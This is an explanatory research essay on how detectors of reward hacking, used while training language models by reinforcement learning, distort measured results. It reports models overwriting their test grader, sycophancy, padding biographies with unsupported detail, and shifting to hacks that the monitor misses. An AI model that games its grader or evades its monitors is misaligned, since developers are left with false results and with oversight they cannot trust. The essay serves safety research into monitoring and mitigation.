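# How a behaviour detector used during training distorts measurements of generalisation

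## What a detector is, and what it means for a training method to generalise

Developers train large language models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program or a second model gives the attempt a number called the reward, and training updates the model's parameters to make high-reward attempts more likely. Scoring rules have flaws that models learn to exploit. Researchers therefore run detectors over the attempts, use the results to steer training away from the unwanted behaviour, and report how far that behaviour fell. The model may have stopped the behaviour altogether, or it may have stopped only the forms of it that the detector catches. A researcher who measures the result with the same detector, or a closely related one, cannot tell which happened.

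### Rollouts, rewards and reward hacking

One complete attempt is a rollout: a full response, or a full sequence of actions where the model uses tools, that the model produces during training and that then receives a score. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), is a common way to turn scores into updates; *SPS* (2026), a paper on exploration in reinforcement learning, counts it among the most widely used for language models. GRPO samples a group of G rollouts for the same prompt and compares them with one another. Let μ be the average of the group's G rewards and σ their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread. A rollout i with reward r_i then has the advantage

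$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

In the basic version, every token of the rollout gets this same advantage. The update raises the probability of those tokens if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that the advantage only measures how a response compares with the other responses to the same prompt.

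In a group of 16 rollouts that each earn a reward of 1 or 0, each success has an advantage of 1 if eight succeed. If only one succeeds, its advantage is about 3.9, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. The formula has no term for how a rollout earned its reward, so within a group, a correct solution and a trick with the same reward get the same advantage. If the trick is the only success in the group, its advantage is about 3.9.

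Reward hacking is earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the intended task. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for detectors, uses the term more widely, to include gaming an evaluation outside training. It sorts the examples in eleven public datasets into six categories, listed here with an example of each: output style gaming (padding an answer with wording the scorer rewards), sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes), evaluation gaming (hard-coding the expected outputs), environment exploitation (changing a timeout so that a failing check passes), reward tampering (overwriting the grading function) and deception (hiding how a result was obtained). A hack mode is one distinct trick, such as hard-coding the expected outputs.

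### A coding task in which the model can replace its grader

*Steering RL Training* (2025), a benchmark of ways to prevent reward hacking, includes a small task that other researchers have since reused. Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, receives medium and hard programming problems from the practice site LeetCode, such as finding the median of two sorted arrays. The prompt ends with a note that the solution "will be evaluated by calling a function called run_tests()". That function contains the test cases as assertions, which are statements that raise an error when a condition is false.

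The flaw is that the model's response can define its own run_tests(), which then replaces the real one. The prompt does not mention this possibility. A run_tests() containing only a return statement passes every solution, including wrong ones. The model also found less blatant versions that printed results without checking them, checked only the easy examples from the problem statement, or used incorrect test cases that matched the model's own incorrect answer.

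*Steering RL Training* counts a response as reward hacking if it passes the run_tests() that the model wrote and fails the full set of official tests. A response that overwrites the grader and also solves the problem counts only as an attempted hack. This is a reasonable choice, but under it a simple search for "def run_tests" would misclassify every such response as reward hacking.

The experimenters train with GRPO for 200 steps, with 16 rollouts per prompt and 256 rollouts per step. They update only a low-rank adapter, which consists of small matrices added alongside the network's large, frozen weight matrices. Before training, the model hacks or tries to hack in 0.09% of responses, so whatever hacking appears later is a product of the training. Without countermeasures, hacking becomes the dominant behaviour within about 100 steps. For the final evaluation, they draw the function's name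 at random from ten similar ones, to rule out that the model has merely memorised the string "run_tests".

### Detectors and their errors

A detector, which many papers call a "monitor", is any program, probe or judge model that flags rollouts as containing the unwanted behaviour. The simplest kind is a rule, a fixed program that searches for a keyword or runs a check. A probe is a small classifier that reads the network's internal activations instead of its text. *Steering RL Training* fits one to the activations that hacking and honest responses produce in the untrained model. A judge model is another language model instructed to look for the behaviour. In the same benchmark, the judge is Claude Haiku 4.5, which receives a list of typical hacks and must answer 1 or 0.

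A detector's precision is the share of flagged rollouts that contain the behaviour, and its recall is the share of rollouts with the behaviour that it flags. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can hide a large difference between precision and recall. For example, the Haiku judge was right on only about half of the training rollouts but still flagged roughly 85 to 95% of the hacks.

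Precision also depends on how common the behaviour is. Quan and colleagues tested six inexpensive language models as judges on 5,021 responses. One of the best, Qwen 3.5 Flash, wrongly flagged 3.5% of clean responses, while the weakest, GPT-5 Nano, wrongly flagged 35%. Suppose a judge with the 3.5% rate also catches 90% of hacks. If half the rollouts are hacks, 96% of its flags are correct, but if only one rollout in a hundred is a hack, that falls to 21%. The same detector is therefore much less precise at the start of a training run, when hacks are rare, than after the model has learned to hack often.

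Recall is an average too, and this matters more for generalisation. A detector with 90% recall might miss a random 10% of hacks, or it might always catch nine of ten equally common hack modes and never catch the tenth. Random misses give the model no particular kind of hack to learn. A kind of misbehaviour that the detector systematically misses is a blind spot, and a model can learn to misbehave in that way. Off-the-shelf judges do have uneven coverage. On two collections of long transcripts with tool use, the recall of the four stronger judges was 25 to 28 percentage points lower than on the other sources. Those transcripts also differ from the rest in many other ways, so Quan and colleagues do not attribute the drop to tool use itself.

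Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, deliberately give their detectors blind spots. In one environment, the detector flags every rollout that swaps the test for a trivial one, but none that hack in other ways. The researchers also warn that an unflagged rollout is not necessarily clean.

### Two verdicts on the same rollout

Let D be the detector's verdict on a rollout, 1 if flagged and 0 if not. Let E be the verdict of the target grader, which measures the unwanted behaviour for the final reported result and is ideally ground truth. In the run_tests() task, E comes from executing the official tests.

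D and E can be the same function. Some runs in *Steering RL Training* use the official tests as the detector, mainly to find out what a perfect detector could achieve. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the two strictly apart. It tests its detectors under what it calls judge-blind protocols, in which no detector has access to the unbiased judge or the reference labels, so each must infer hacking from the visible course of training.

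A method generalises, in the sense at issue here, if it reduces E-behaviour by more than the information in D accounts for. The rate of unwanted behaviour splits into two parts:

$$P(E=1) = P(E=1, D=1) + P(E=1, D=0)$$

A method that receives D has direct information about the flagged part. The evidence for generalisation has to come from the unflagged part, which must end up smaller than it would be after the same training without the method. Invented figures make the difference visible (they assume that the detector raises no false alarms):

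| Outcome of training | Hacks that D flags | Hacks that D misses | Rate measured by E | Rate measured by D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No method applied | 50% | 10% | 60% | 50% |
| Only flagged hacks disappear | 0% | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Unflagged hacks become rarer as well | 0% | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| The model moves to unflagged hacks | 0% | 40% | 40% | 0% |

All three treated models score perfectly under D. Under E, removing only the hacks that D flags would account for the whole fall from 60% to 10%, even though that fall looks like a strong result. Only the model that ends at 2% gives any support to the claim of generalisation, and the strength of that support depends on which hacks D had been missing. If D missed random instances of a trick it usually catches, the model has only stopped using that one trick. If D missed a whole hack mode and that mode also became rarer, the result is more interesting.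 When D and E are identical, the column of missed hacks is empty by construction, so the experiment can show that the effect carries over to new problems but can't show anything about misbehaviour that D misses.

### Detector leakage

Statisticians call the general fault data leakage. According to the guide *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), it occurs when a model is developed using information that will be unavailable for the predictions it is meant to make. Under this definition, whether an input counts as leakage depends on what the model is for. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for science that uses machine learning, gives the example of a commercial tool for predicting sepsis that used antibiotics as an input. Doctors give antibiotics once they suspect an infection, so part of the tool's apparent ability to predict sepsis came from suspicions doctors already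 had.

Detector leakage is the corresponding fault in training against misbehaviour. It occurs when verdicts on training rollouts give the method information about what the target grader measures, and the method would not have that information in its claimed use. The phrase is a description, not an established term.

Leakage comes in degrees. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026), a study of classifiers for tabular data, finds that different kinds of leakage expose a learner to very different information, and it estimates their severity instead of only labelling leakage as present or absent. Detectors vary in the same way. A detector identical to E reveals E's answer for every rollout, while a keyword rule for one hack mode reveals little about the others. Using different graders for training and evaluation does not by itself rule out leakage, because both may make the same mistakes. *Should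 We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), an essay on using imperfect measures of good behaviour in training, asks how strongly the failures of the evaluation measure correlate with those of the training measure. (CoT, or chain of thought, is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.)

### Three uses of a detector

Leakage depends on where the detector's verdicts go. If a team runs a detector over every rollout, but neither the training program nor anyone on the project reads the results until the end, then nothing about E reaches the model and there is no leakage, however good the detector is.

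The training program can instead use the detector's verdicts to change the updates. It may subtract a penalty from the reward of a flagged rollout, leave that rollout out of the update, or confine its effect to certain parameters, as in gradient routing. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* explains that after training against a measure, for example with a penalty, we should expect behaviour that looks good by that measure even if the model is misaligned. A good final score is therefore only weak evidence that the model is aligned.

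In the remaining case, the verdicts are not used in training updates, but researchers look at them to decide which settings to try, when to stop, or which finished model to keep. *Data Leakage in Notebooks* (2022) observes that a person who looks at data to make decisions can cause overfitting, just as an algorithm can. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (MacDermott, 2025) argues that this problem is far milder than that of training on the verdicts. In its toy calculation, 10 of 100 models are aligned. A test passes 90% of the aligned models and fails 90% of the misaligned ones, but each misaligned model that fails has almost the same parameters as some other misaligned model that would pass. If developers add a penalty for failing, training probably just shifts the misaligned models to those neighbours, and a model that passes still has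 only a 10% chance of being aligned. If they instead keep the test until the end and discard every model that fails, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned models remain, so the chance is 50%.

The 50% follows from the arithmetic, but the 10% is MacDermott's judgement about how training would behave. The calculation assumes that developers draw each new model at random. Real teams use the last score to choose their next attempt, and MacDermott grants that this can lead to overfitting. Even with random draws, every surviving model passes the test because the team discarded the others, so the survivors' pass rate no longer measures anything. Calculating the 50% requires knowing the test's error rates from another source.

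### Why a spoiled inference can leave a sound model

Training with a detector can still improve the model. Suppose a company trains on the run_tests() task with the official tests as its detector, and the model stops overwriting the grader. That improvement is real. If the company will have the same tests whenever it trains on such tasks, the result holds for that use. By the definition above, nothing has leaked, because the tests will always be available to the method.

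The problem arises when readers take the same experiment as support for a broader claim, such as "this method suppresses reward hacking", and apply that claim to hacks that nobody has a detector for. On those hacks, the method would have to work without the detector's verdicts that it had in the experiment. *Steering RL Training* acknowledges that developers will often have no ground-truth detector in practice. Under a penalty, Ward and colleagues' model stopped using the one hack that the detector could flag and took up another. They note that a practitioner who had only that detector might have declared the model free of hacks.

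## How a detector's verdicts change the model through penalties and screening

GRPO reinforces a successful hack as strongly as a correct solution unless the training program uses a detector's verdicts to treat them differently. The program can penalise a flagged rollout by subtracting from its reward, or screen it by leaving it out of the update. Either way, flagging one rollout also changes how the model learns from the other rollouts in its group.

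### The two formulas

As before, r_i is the reward of rollout i, and D_i is 1 if the detector flags it and 0 if not. Under a penalty of size λ, the reward becomes r_i − λD_i. The program then computes the group's average μ_λ and standard deviation σ_λ from these reduced rewards:

$$A_i^{\text{penalty}} = \frac{(r_i - \lambda D_i) - \mu_\lambda}{\sigma_\lambda}$$

Under screening, the program computes the average μ_K and the standard deviation σ_K from the unflagged rollouts alone:

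$$A_i^{\text{screening}} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{r_i - \mu_K}{\sigma_K} & \text{if } D_i = 0 \\[2ex] 0 & \text{if } D_i = 1 \end{cases}$$

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) implements screening this way. The KL term in its update, which holds the model close to its starting point whatever the reward, still applies to flagged rollouts. If all the remaining rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about the task from that group. Heavy screening makes such groups more common.

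In *Steering RL Training*, by the same three researchers, a response earns 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for correct formatting. They set the penalty λ to 3, so a flagged hack keeps only the 0.5 points for formatting, the same as an honest wrong answer.

### One group worked by hand

The benchmark uses groups of 16, but a group of eight is enough to show the effect. Suppose two rollouts solve the problem honestly, two overwrite run_tests() so that a wrong solution passes, and four are honest but wrong. Without a detector, the two correct rollouts and the two that overwrite the tests each earn 3.5, while the other four each earn 0.5. The average is 2 and the standard deviation is 1.5, so the advantages are +1 for the first four and −1 for the rest.

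Now suppose the detector flags one hack and misses the other. Under the penalty, the flagged hack's reward drops to 0.5, the average falls to 1.625 and the standard deviation to about 1.45. Under screening, seven rollouts remain, with an average of about 1.79 and a standard deviation of about 1.48.

| Rollout | Number | No detector | Penalty (λ = 3) | Screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 2 | +1.00 | +1.29 | +1.15 |
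| Hack that the detector misses | 1 | +1.00 | +1.29 | +1.15 |
| Hack that the detector flags | 1 | +1.00 | −0.77 | 0 |
| Honest wrong answer | 4 | −1.00 | −0.77 | −0.87 |

The flag helps the correct solutions, as intended, but it helps the missed hack just as much, because catching one hack makes success rarer in the group and GRPO reinforces rare successes more strongly. If the two hacks belong to different hack modes, every flag on one mode therefore strengthens the other. This is one way the detector evasion found in later experiments can arise. False alarms also strengthen hacks. If the detector had flagged one of the correct solutions instead, that solution would have dropped to −0.77 under the penalty, and both hacks would have risen to +1.29.

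The size of the penalty matters most on problems that the model cannot solve. Suppose the detector flags the only hack in a group whose other seven answers are wrong. If λ is 3, all eight rollouts receive a reward of 0.5 and every advantage is zero, so the penalty does no more than screening would. If λ is 4, the hack receives a reward of −0.5 and its advantage is about −2.65. The update then discourages the hack, but it also slightly reinforces the seven wrong answers, which each have an advantage of about +0.38.

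### How many verdicts the method receives

A run of 200 steps with 256 rollouts each produces 51,200 verdicts, or about 52 for each of the benchmark's 992 training problems. Each verdict carries at most one bit of information, and the average is much lower when hacks are rare (about 0.08 bits if one rollout in a hundred is a hack). That is still a large number of labels, and in the ground-truth runs each label is the same quantity that the final evaluation measures.

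With this many verdicts, a detector can be wrong often and still steer the model. To simulate weaker detectors, the experimenters took the ground-truth verdicts and flipped a random share of them. Suppose the detector flags a share q of the hacks and a share f of the other rollouts. A hack then loses λq points on average and any other rollout loses λf, so the penalty puts hacks at a disadvantage of

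$$\lambda (q - f)$$

A detector with 90% accuracy flags the behaviour 90% of the time when it is present (q = 0.9) and 10% of the time when it is absent (f = 0.1). With a penalty of 3 points per flag (λ = 3), the behaviour scores 2.4 points lower on average. The gap is still 1.2 points at 70% accuracy and disappears only at 50%. Individual verdicts are unreliable, but their errors follow no pattern, so over thousands of rollouts the model still learns which behaviour loses points.

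### What happened on the run_tests() task

Without a countermeasure, the trained models hacked on about 79% of the evaluation problems. On another 14%, they solved the problem but overwrote the grader anyway. With ground-truth verdicts, the penalty reduced hacking to about 0%, and screening reduced it to 0.9%. When the verdicts had a simulated accuracy of 90%, the penalty left hacking at 15% on average. But a penalty based on a probe that was right on only 80% of the training rollouts reduced hacking to 0%.

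The runs behind these averages varied widely. The experimenters ran each condition with three random seeds, numbers that fix the random choices in a run. In most runs, hacking either stayed near zero or rose to between 40 and 60%. The average of 15% comes from three runs, and hacking took off in only one of them, so the average describes none of them well. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, a paper version of the benchmark, also warns about variability across runs.

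Three seeds are too few to compare the probe with the simulated detector reliably, since one had no breakouts in three runs and the other had one. A method that let hacking break out half the time would still produce three clean runs one time in eight. The comparison between penalties and screening uses more runs: across all five detectors, hacking rose above 20% in four of the 15 screening runs and one of the 15 penalty runs. That favours penalties, but Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.33, so chance could easily explain the gap.

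The probe's 80% accuracy is also less puzzling given the kind of errors it made. Each of its penalty runs contained at most three hacks among 51,200 rollouts, so nearly all of its roughly 10,000 errors per run must have been false alarms. The simulated detector let a tenth of all hacks through at full reward. Accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, but only a missed hack reinforces hacking. *Steering RL Training* raises the possibility that the probe was responding to precursors of hacking, in which case some of the false alarms would have been useful.

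False alarms also do damage, either by teaching the model to avoid harmless features of its code or by depriving it of good examples. Models trained with less accurate detectors solved fewer problems. With equally accurate detectors, screening preserved coding ability slightly better than penalties did, by 2.3 percentage points.

### How a penalty run failed

The failed run with 90% accuracy shows what an occasional missed hack can do. Around step 50, a few hacks escaped the detector and pushed the average reward for hacking above the average for all rollouts, so the updates began to reinforce it. By about step 100, hacks made up some 20% of rollouts, around 50 in each batch of 256. At that volume the average reward for a hack settled at its expected value:

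$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8$$

An honest wrong answer earns only 0.5, so hacking still had the higher expected reward on problems the model could not solve, even though the detector caught nine hacks in ten. With a penalty of λ and a detection rate of q, a hack earns 3.5 − λq on average, which is less than 0.5 only if λ is greater than 3/q, or 3.33 when q is 0.9. The experimenters propose a penalty of 4, which would lower the expected reward for hacking to −0.10, but they expect the larger penalty to do more harm when it is applied to rollouts that did not hack.

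The rewards favour honest attempts on problems that the model can sometimes solve. In their later paper, Wong and colleagues estimate that an honest attempt earns about 1.25 points on average, assuming that the model solves 35% of problems and that the detector wrongly penalises a tenth of its honest attempts. That is more than the 0.8 points for a hack. However, GRPO compares attempts only within each group, so if a group has no correct solution, there is no honest success to compare with a hack that the detector missed.

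### Why perfect screening still left some hacking

Hacking rose slowly during training even though screening with ground-truth verdicts removed every hack from the updates. The experimenters had expected no hacking. They attribute the rise to correlated behaviour, because the model kept overwriting the grader, more and more often, in responses that did not count as full hacks.

The formulas suggest a more specific reason. If the detector flags both hacks in the group of eight, screening leaves two correct solutions with an advantage of about +1.41 each and four wrong answers with about −0.71. Suppose the model solves a third of such problems whether or not it overwrites run_tests(). If it overwrites the function and its solution is correct, the response counts only as an attempted hack, stays in the update and gets +1.41. If its solution is wrong, the response is a hack and gets 0. Responses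 that overwrite the function therefore average +0.47, while honest responses get +1.41 or −0.71 and average zero. Screening thus encourages overwriting by removing the negative advantage for failed solutions. Under a penalty of 3, a failed solution gets the same negative advantage with or without overwriting, so this incentive disappears. This is consistent with the ground-truth penalty runs, which had few or no such increases.

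### What a perfect detector can establish

The ground-truth runs put an upper bound on what better verdicts could achieve with these interventions. To the experimenters' surprise, the treated models solved more problems than a model trained without the loophole. They present this as evidence that it is possible in principle to suppress hacking without losing ability.

However, the official tests serve as both D and E in these runs, so the low rates cannot show generalisation to hacks that a detector misses.

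The simulated detectors also have this limitation. At 90% accuracy, D and E disagree at random on a tenth of rollouts. The detectors therefore flag every hack mode nine times in ten, so the method never has to work without information about a mode.

The probe is a separate function, but it was also trained on labelled examples of the behaviour under test. Its training set contained responses from models that had already learned to hack, on held-out problems with the same loophole and two related ones. The 0% result therefore shows that such examples can be enough when ground truth is unavailable during the run. It does not show how the penalty would affect a hack that the developers have no examples of. Wong and colleagues later used ten seeds and a probe trained on general examples of deception, and the simulated detectors did at least as well as this probe, even at lower accuracy.

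The dependence on labels also appears outside this benchmark. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a testbed for the emergence of reward hacking, compares flat penalties for detected hacks with several alternatives on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another open model. It concludes that all of them need some access to the true reward or to labels for hacking, although they differ in what they need and when.

### Removing the examples without removing the tendency

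A model can hack more after training even when a filter has removed every hack from the training data. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) showed this in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*. They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems together with the test cases, one of which was wrong. The model could pass them all only by writing a special case for the faulty test, which counted as a hack.

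The experimenters sampled responses using a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the problem) that told the model to pass the tests even by special-casing. The model hacked 28% of the time with this prompt. They drew ten responses per problem, selected ones that a judge model rated as honest, filtered out any remaining hacks and inspected the results by hand. They then trained the model on these honest responses with the system prompt removed.

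On new problems of the same kind, the trained model hacked significantly more often than before training. A model trained on honest responses with the original prompt kept hacked less, as expected. Both runs used the same filter, so the labels cannot explain the difference.

The most likely explanation is the reasoning that preceded the answers. Half of the selected responses mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% identified one of them as wrong. The filter checked only the final solution, but training reinforced the whole response. Training without the system prompt taught the model to focus on the tests in its reasoning without being prompted, and it sometimes acted on that reasoning.

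Azarbal and colleagues also considered whether the responses carried GPT-4o-mini's traits in patterns no reader would notice, since a model's outputs can pass on its traits to a copy of the same model this way. To test this, they trained other OpenAI models on the same responses. In every case, removing the prompt led to more hacking than keeping it, so hidden patterns specific to GPT-4o-mini cannot be the whole explanation. Compared with before training, hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often to begin with. In those two models, the examples of honest answers apparently had more effect than the suspect reasoning.

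One reader objected that filtering may favour problems on which hacking is unnatural, so that the only remaining trace of the tendency to hack is talk of passing the tests. Drawing ten responses per problem reduces this bias, because even a problem that invites hacking usually yields at least one honest answer, but some bias may remain. Training on the answers without the reasoning would test the explanation more directly.

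The experiment used supervised training on a fixed set of responses, and its authors think this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack today. It is relevant to screening because both procedures select whole responses by a verdict on one feature, so the model also learns whatever else the selected responses have in common. In the run_tests() task that was the habit of overwriting the grader, and here it was reasoning about how to pass the tests. A penalty can at least discourage such features when they occur in flagged rollouts, but not when they occur in rollouts the detector doesn't flag.

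Filtering can still work well when the tendency comes from the examples being removed. In *Countdown-Code*, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned its tendency to hack from supervised training, before reinforcement learning began. When the experimenters removed the hacks from the supervised data, hacking stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, without any penalty.

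## Why the reported rate can fall further than the behaviour

In the run_tests() experiments, the hacking rates came from the official tests. A developer without ground truth knows only the share of rollouts that the detector flags, and a fall in that share can mislead in two ways. With detector leakage, the behaviour does become rarer, but only because the method used the detector's verdicts to determine what to suppress. The reported fall is then accurate, but it is wrong to attribute it to generalisation. With loss of recall, the detector catches a smaller share of the misbehaviour as training changes the model, so the reported rate falls faster than the true rate.

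Loss of recall and leakage can both occur in a single run. Ground truth can be used to detect a loss of recall because it includes the hacks that the detector misses. It does not reveal leakage, because leakage reduces the actual rate of hacking.

### A formula for the reported rate

Let h be the true rate of misbehaviour, s the detector's recall and f its false-positive rate, which is the share of clean rollouts that it flags. The reported rate R is then

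$$R = s \cdot h + f \cdot (1 - h)$$

In a hypothetical example, a model hacks in 80% of rollouts and the detector raises no false alarms (f = 0). Training against the detector reduces hacking to 30%, but the detector's recall also drops from 0.9 to 0.1.

| | Before | After | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate h | 0.80 | 0.30 | 62.5% |
| Recall s | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
| Reported rate R | 0.72 | 0.03 | 96% |
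| R divided by the old recall | 0.80 | 0.03 | 96% |

The hacks that the detector catches fall from 72% of rollouts to 3%, while the ones it misses rise from 8% to 27%. Recall can fall this way even if the detector doesn't change, because recall is an average over the hacks the model currently produces, and penalising flagged rollouts makes the flagged kinds rarer.

A worse detector with stable recall would have given a better answer. If recall had been 0.4 throughout, the reported rate would have fallen from 0.32 to 0.12, which is exactly 62.5%. When f is zero, the relative fall in the reported rate is

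$$1 - \frac{s_1}{s_0} \cdot \frac{h_1}{h_0}$$

where 0 marks the values before training and 1 the values after. Only the change in recall distorts it.

A constant rate of false alarms has the opposite effect. With s fixed at 0.9 and f at 0.1, the same improvement in behaviour would lower the reported rate from 0.74 to 0.34, a fall of 54%, which understates the improvement. But f can also fall during training, because a penalty discourages harmless features that set off the detector. In one coding run by Wong and colleagues, a probe flagged about 60% of rollouts at the start and almost none after 400 steps. The model never hacked during that run, so every flag was a false alarm and the apparent improvement came entirely from the fall in f.

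### Why recall measured before training cannot correct the figure

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Their standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, solves the formula for h:

$$\hat{h} = \frac{R - f}{s - f}$$

This correction works if s and f are accurate for the rollouts being measured. In the invented example, dividing by the old recall of 0.9 gives the right rate before training (0.72 / 0.9 = 0.80) but one that is far too low afterwards (0.03 / 0.9 = 0.033, when the true rate is 0.30). The corrected figures still show a fall of 96%, because dividing both rates by the same number doesn't change their ratio.

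The coding run without any hacking shows how far recall can fall unnoticed. Before the run, the probe caught 89% of the hacks in a labelled set that other models had produced, and after the run it caught 48%. If the model had then started hacking in half its rollouts, a developer who assumed 89% recall and no false alarms would have estimated a hacking rate of about 27%.

Recall is also difficult to measure before training. An untrained model may hardly ever hack, as on the coding task, so the developer has to take examples of hacking from elsewhere, and these may not resemble the hacks that the model later finds. On a task in which the model wrote biographies, a probe caught 68% of hacks in the data available before training, but only about 30% of those that emerged during training.

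A more reliable check is to label a random sample of unflagged rollouts after training. In the invented example, 27 of every 97 unflagged rollouts are hacks, so a sample of 100 would contain about 28 hacks. A small sample is less useful if misbehaviour has become rare, because finding no hacks in 100 unflagged rollouts is still compatible with a rate of about 3% across all unflagged rollouts. The check also requires a labeller, human or automated, that doesn't miss the same kinds of hacks as the detector.

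### Three tasks with a known loophole

Wong and colleagues built three tasks to compare detectors under training. In each task, Qwen3-4B learns to hack without being prompted to. They ran each condition with ten seeds. The coding task is the run_tests() task from their earlier benchmark.

In the medical task, the model answers patients' questions. Each prompt ends with a leading question that suggests a diagnosis, which is wrong half the time. The model earns 1 point for agreeing with a physician's reference answer and 0.5 for agreeing with the patient's wrong suggestion. The hack is sycophancy, which the model learns even though correct answers earn more points.

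In the biography task, the model writes a paragraph about a famous person and earns reward for accuracy, detail and writing quality. The loophole is that detail counts double. Without a countermeasure, the detail score rose from 0.30 to 0.96, and the share of claims supported by Wikipedia fell from 23% to 11%. A biography counts as a hack if its detail score is above 0.70 and fewer than 20% of its claims are supported.

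The experimenters trained most of their probes on out-of-domain data, meaning general examples of deception, sycophancy or hallucination unrelated to the tasks. For the coding task, they also trained an in-domain probe on responses from models that had already learned to overwrite the tests. The judge models received a description of the scoring and a general list of ways to manipulate an evaluation, but no mention of the loophole.

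These choices limit leakage but don't eliminate it. Probes and judges produce scores, so someone has to choose the threshold above which a response is flagged. For the judges, and for the probes in the medical and biography tasks, the experimenters set the threshold using labelled responses from the same task, which a developer facing an unknown hack would not have.

### How often the detectors failed

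On the coding task, most runs with a plain penalty from the out-of-domain probe or the judge still ended in hacking. Yet on labelled responses beforehand, the probe had caught 51% of hacks and the judge, Qwen3 235B, had caught 67%.

Unlike a judge, a probe scores text using the activations of the model being trained, so it can lose recall as those activations change, even if the text stays the same. To measure this, the experimenters used the probe to score the same responses twice, once with the original model's activations and once with the trained model's. In every run with a probe penalty, the model first took up hacks that the probe would have missed from the start. The activations shifted later, once hacking was already dominant, and this lowered the probe's score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.37).

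The in-domain probe looked far stronger on the labelled set, where it caught 92% of hacks. Its training data came from three unmonitored runs. When the experimenters repeated those runs with the probe as a penalty, hacking never broke out and the activations did not shift. This result is an extreme case of leakage, because the probe had learned from the hacks those same runs produced the first time. Seven runs with new seeds were closer to real use. The probe still suppressed hacking in them, but it deteriorated as a detector, with its scores drifting down by 0.32.

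Accuracy before training did not predict which judges would remain effective during training. GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B had almost the same scores on the labelled coding responses (85% accuracy and 67% recall for both). Yet models trained against GLM 5.1 hacked less and solved 19.4% of problems with the loophole closed, compared with 12.7% for those trained against Qwen3 235B. Wong and colleagues call for testing more judges before relying on this pattern. The pattern fits the strong results of the simulated detectors, since no change in the model's behaviour can reduce their recall.

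Replacing the judge after training is also an unreliable audit. In the first three runs against Qwen3 235B, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, while the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30 to 34%. With only three runs, the confidence intervals are wide (12 to 48% for GLM 5.1), and stronger judges or better prompts might reduce the drop. But a developer who switched to one of these three judges for the final report would have repeated many of the original detector's mistakes.

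### Stronger signals suppress more hacking and invite more evasion

Wong and colleagues write in their abstract that detectors which "leak more learning signal" suppress hacking better but are more often evaded. By "leak" they mean how much the detector influences the reward, whether or not its verdicts reveal anything about the final grader. They measure this influence by dividing the average size of the penalty by the rest of the reward over the first 20 steps, before hacking emerges. Larger penalties, lower thresholds and penalties in proportion to the detector's score all increase it.

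The benefit is clearer than the harm. Greater influence was correlated with less hacking (−0.65), but its correlation with the downward shift in probe scores was only 0.24 in size, which accounts for about 6% of the variation. For judges, the influence measure covered too narrow a range to analyse. The claim about evasion therefore rests mainly on probes, and more on how far their scores moved than on a count of evasions.

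The results at the extremes support it better than the correlation does. When the experimenters doubled the penalty and made it proportional to the probe's score, 40% of runs collapsed into wrong answers that the probe did not flag. These models no longer hacked, so even a ground-truth measure of hacking would have shown success. Wong and colleagues count such runs as failures, which is reasonable because the models had also stopped solving problems. At the other extreme, small or infrequent penalties did not reduce hacking at all, and the model just occasionally lost reward.

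Screening behaved differently from penalties. With probes, it produced no shift in activations, as expected, since the update never pushes the model away from whatever the probe responds to. Some runs still hacked in ways the probe had missed from the start. With judges, screening brought no benefit.

### What the improved designs achieved

For the medical and biography tasks, the experimenters lowered the detectors' thresholds to catch more hacks, replaced the hardest problems with easier ones, and used either a more capable judge or a probe with screening. Easier problems had already helped on the coding task, where 60% of unmonitored runs hacked on the easy set and 100% on the hard one. The table gives the percentage-point change in hacking relative to training without a detector.

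| Task and detector | Plain penalty | Improved design |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, probe | no reduction | −22.4 |
| Medical, judge | some reduction | −23.2 |
| Biography, probe | no reduction | −9 |
| Biography, judge | no reduction | −86.2 |

Both improved designs on the medical task reduced sycophancy to the level of a model trained without the loophole, but the biography probe remained weak. The best judge lowered the hack rate by 86.2 points, so the unmonitored rate must have been at least 86.2%, and the improved probe still left hacks in at least 77% of biographies.

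In an earlier abstract of the paper, on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML, Wong and colleagues reported that better designs cut hacking rates across seeds "from 70-100% to 0%". In the November 2026 version, they claim only that rates fell to before-training levels "in some interventions". The later wording is more reliable because the biography probe does not fit the earlier claim.

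Loss of recall cannot explain these falls, because the rates come from separate graders that compare each answer with a physician's reply or a Wikipedia article. (The medical grader is Qwen3 235B, which is also the judge in most of the experiments, but as a grader it is given the reference answer.) Leakage is harder to exclude because of how the experimenters chose the thresholds. In the medical task, the improved probe caught 75% of hacks in the labelled data, compared with 18% at a stricter setting, but it also flagged 48% of clean responses. If those error rates held throughout training, the probe would give a hacking rate of 48% for a model that never hacked, so its raw flag rate would be almost useless as a measurement even though the probe helped as a training signal.

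### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning by accident

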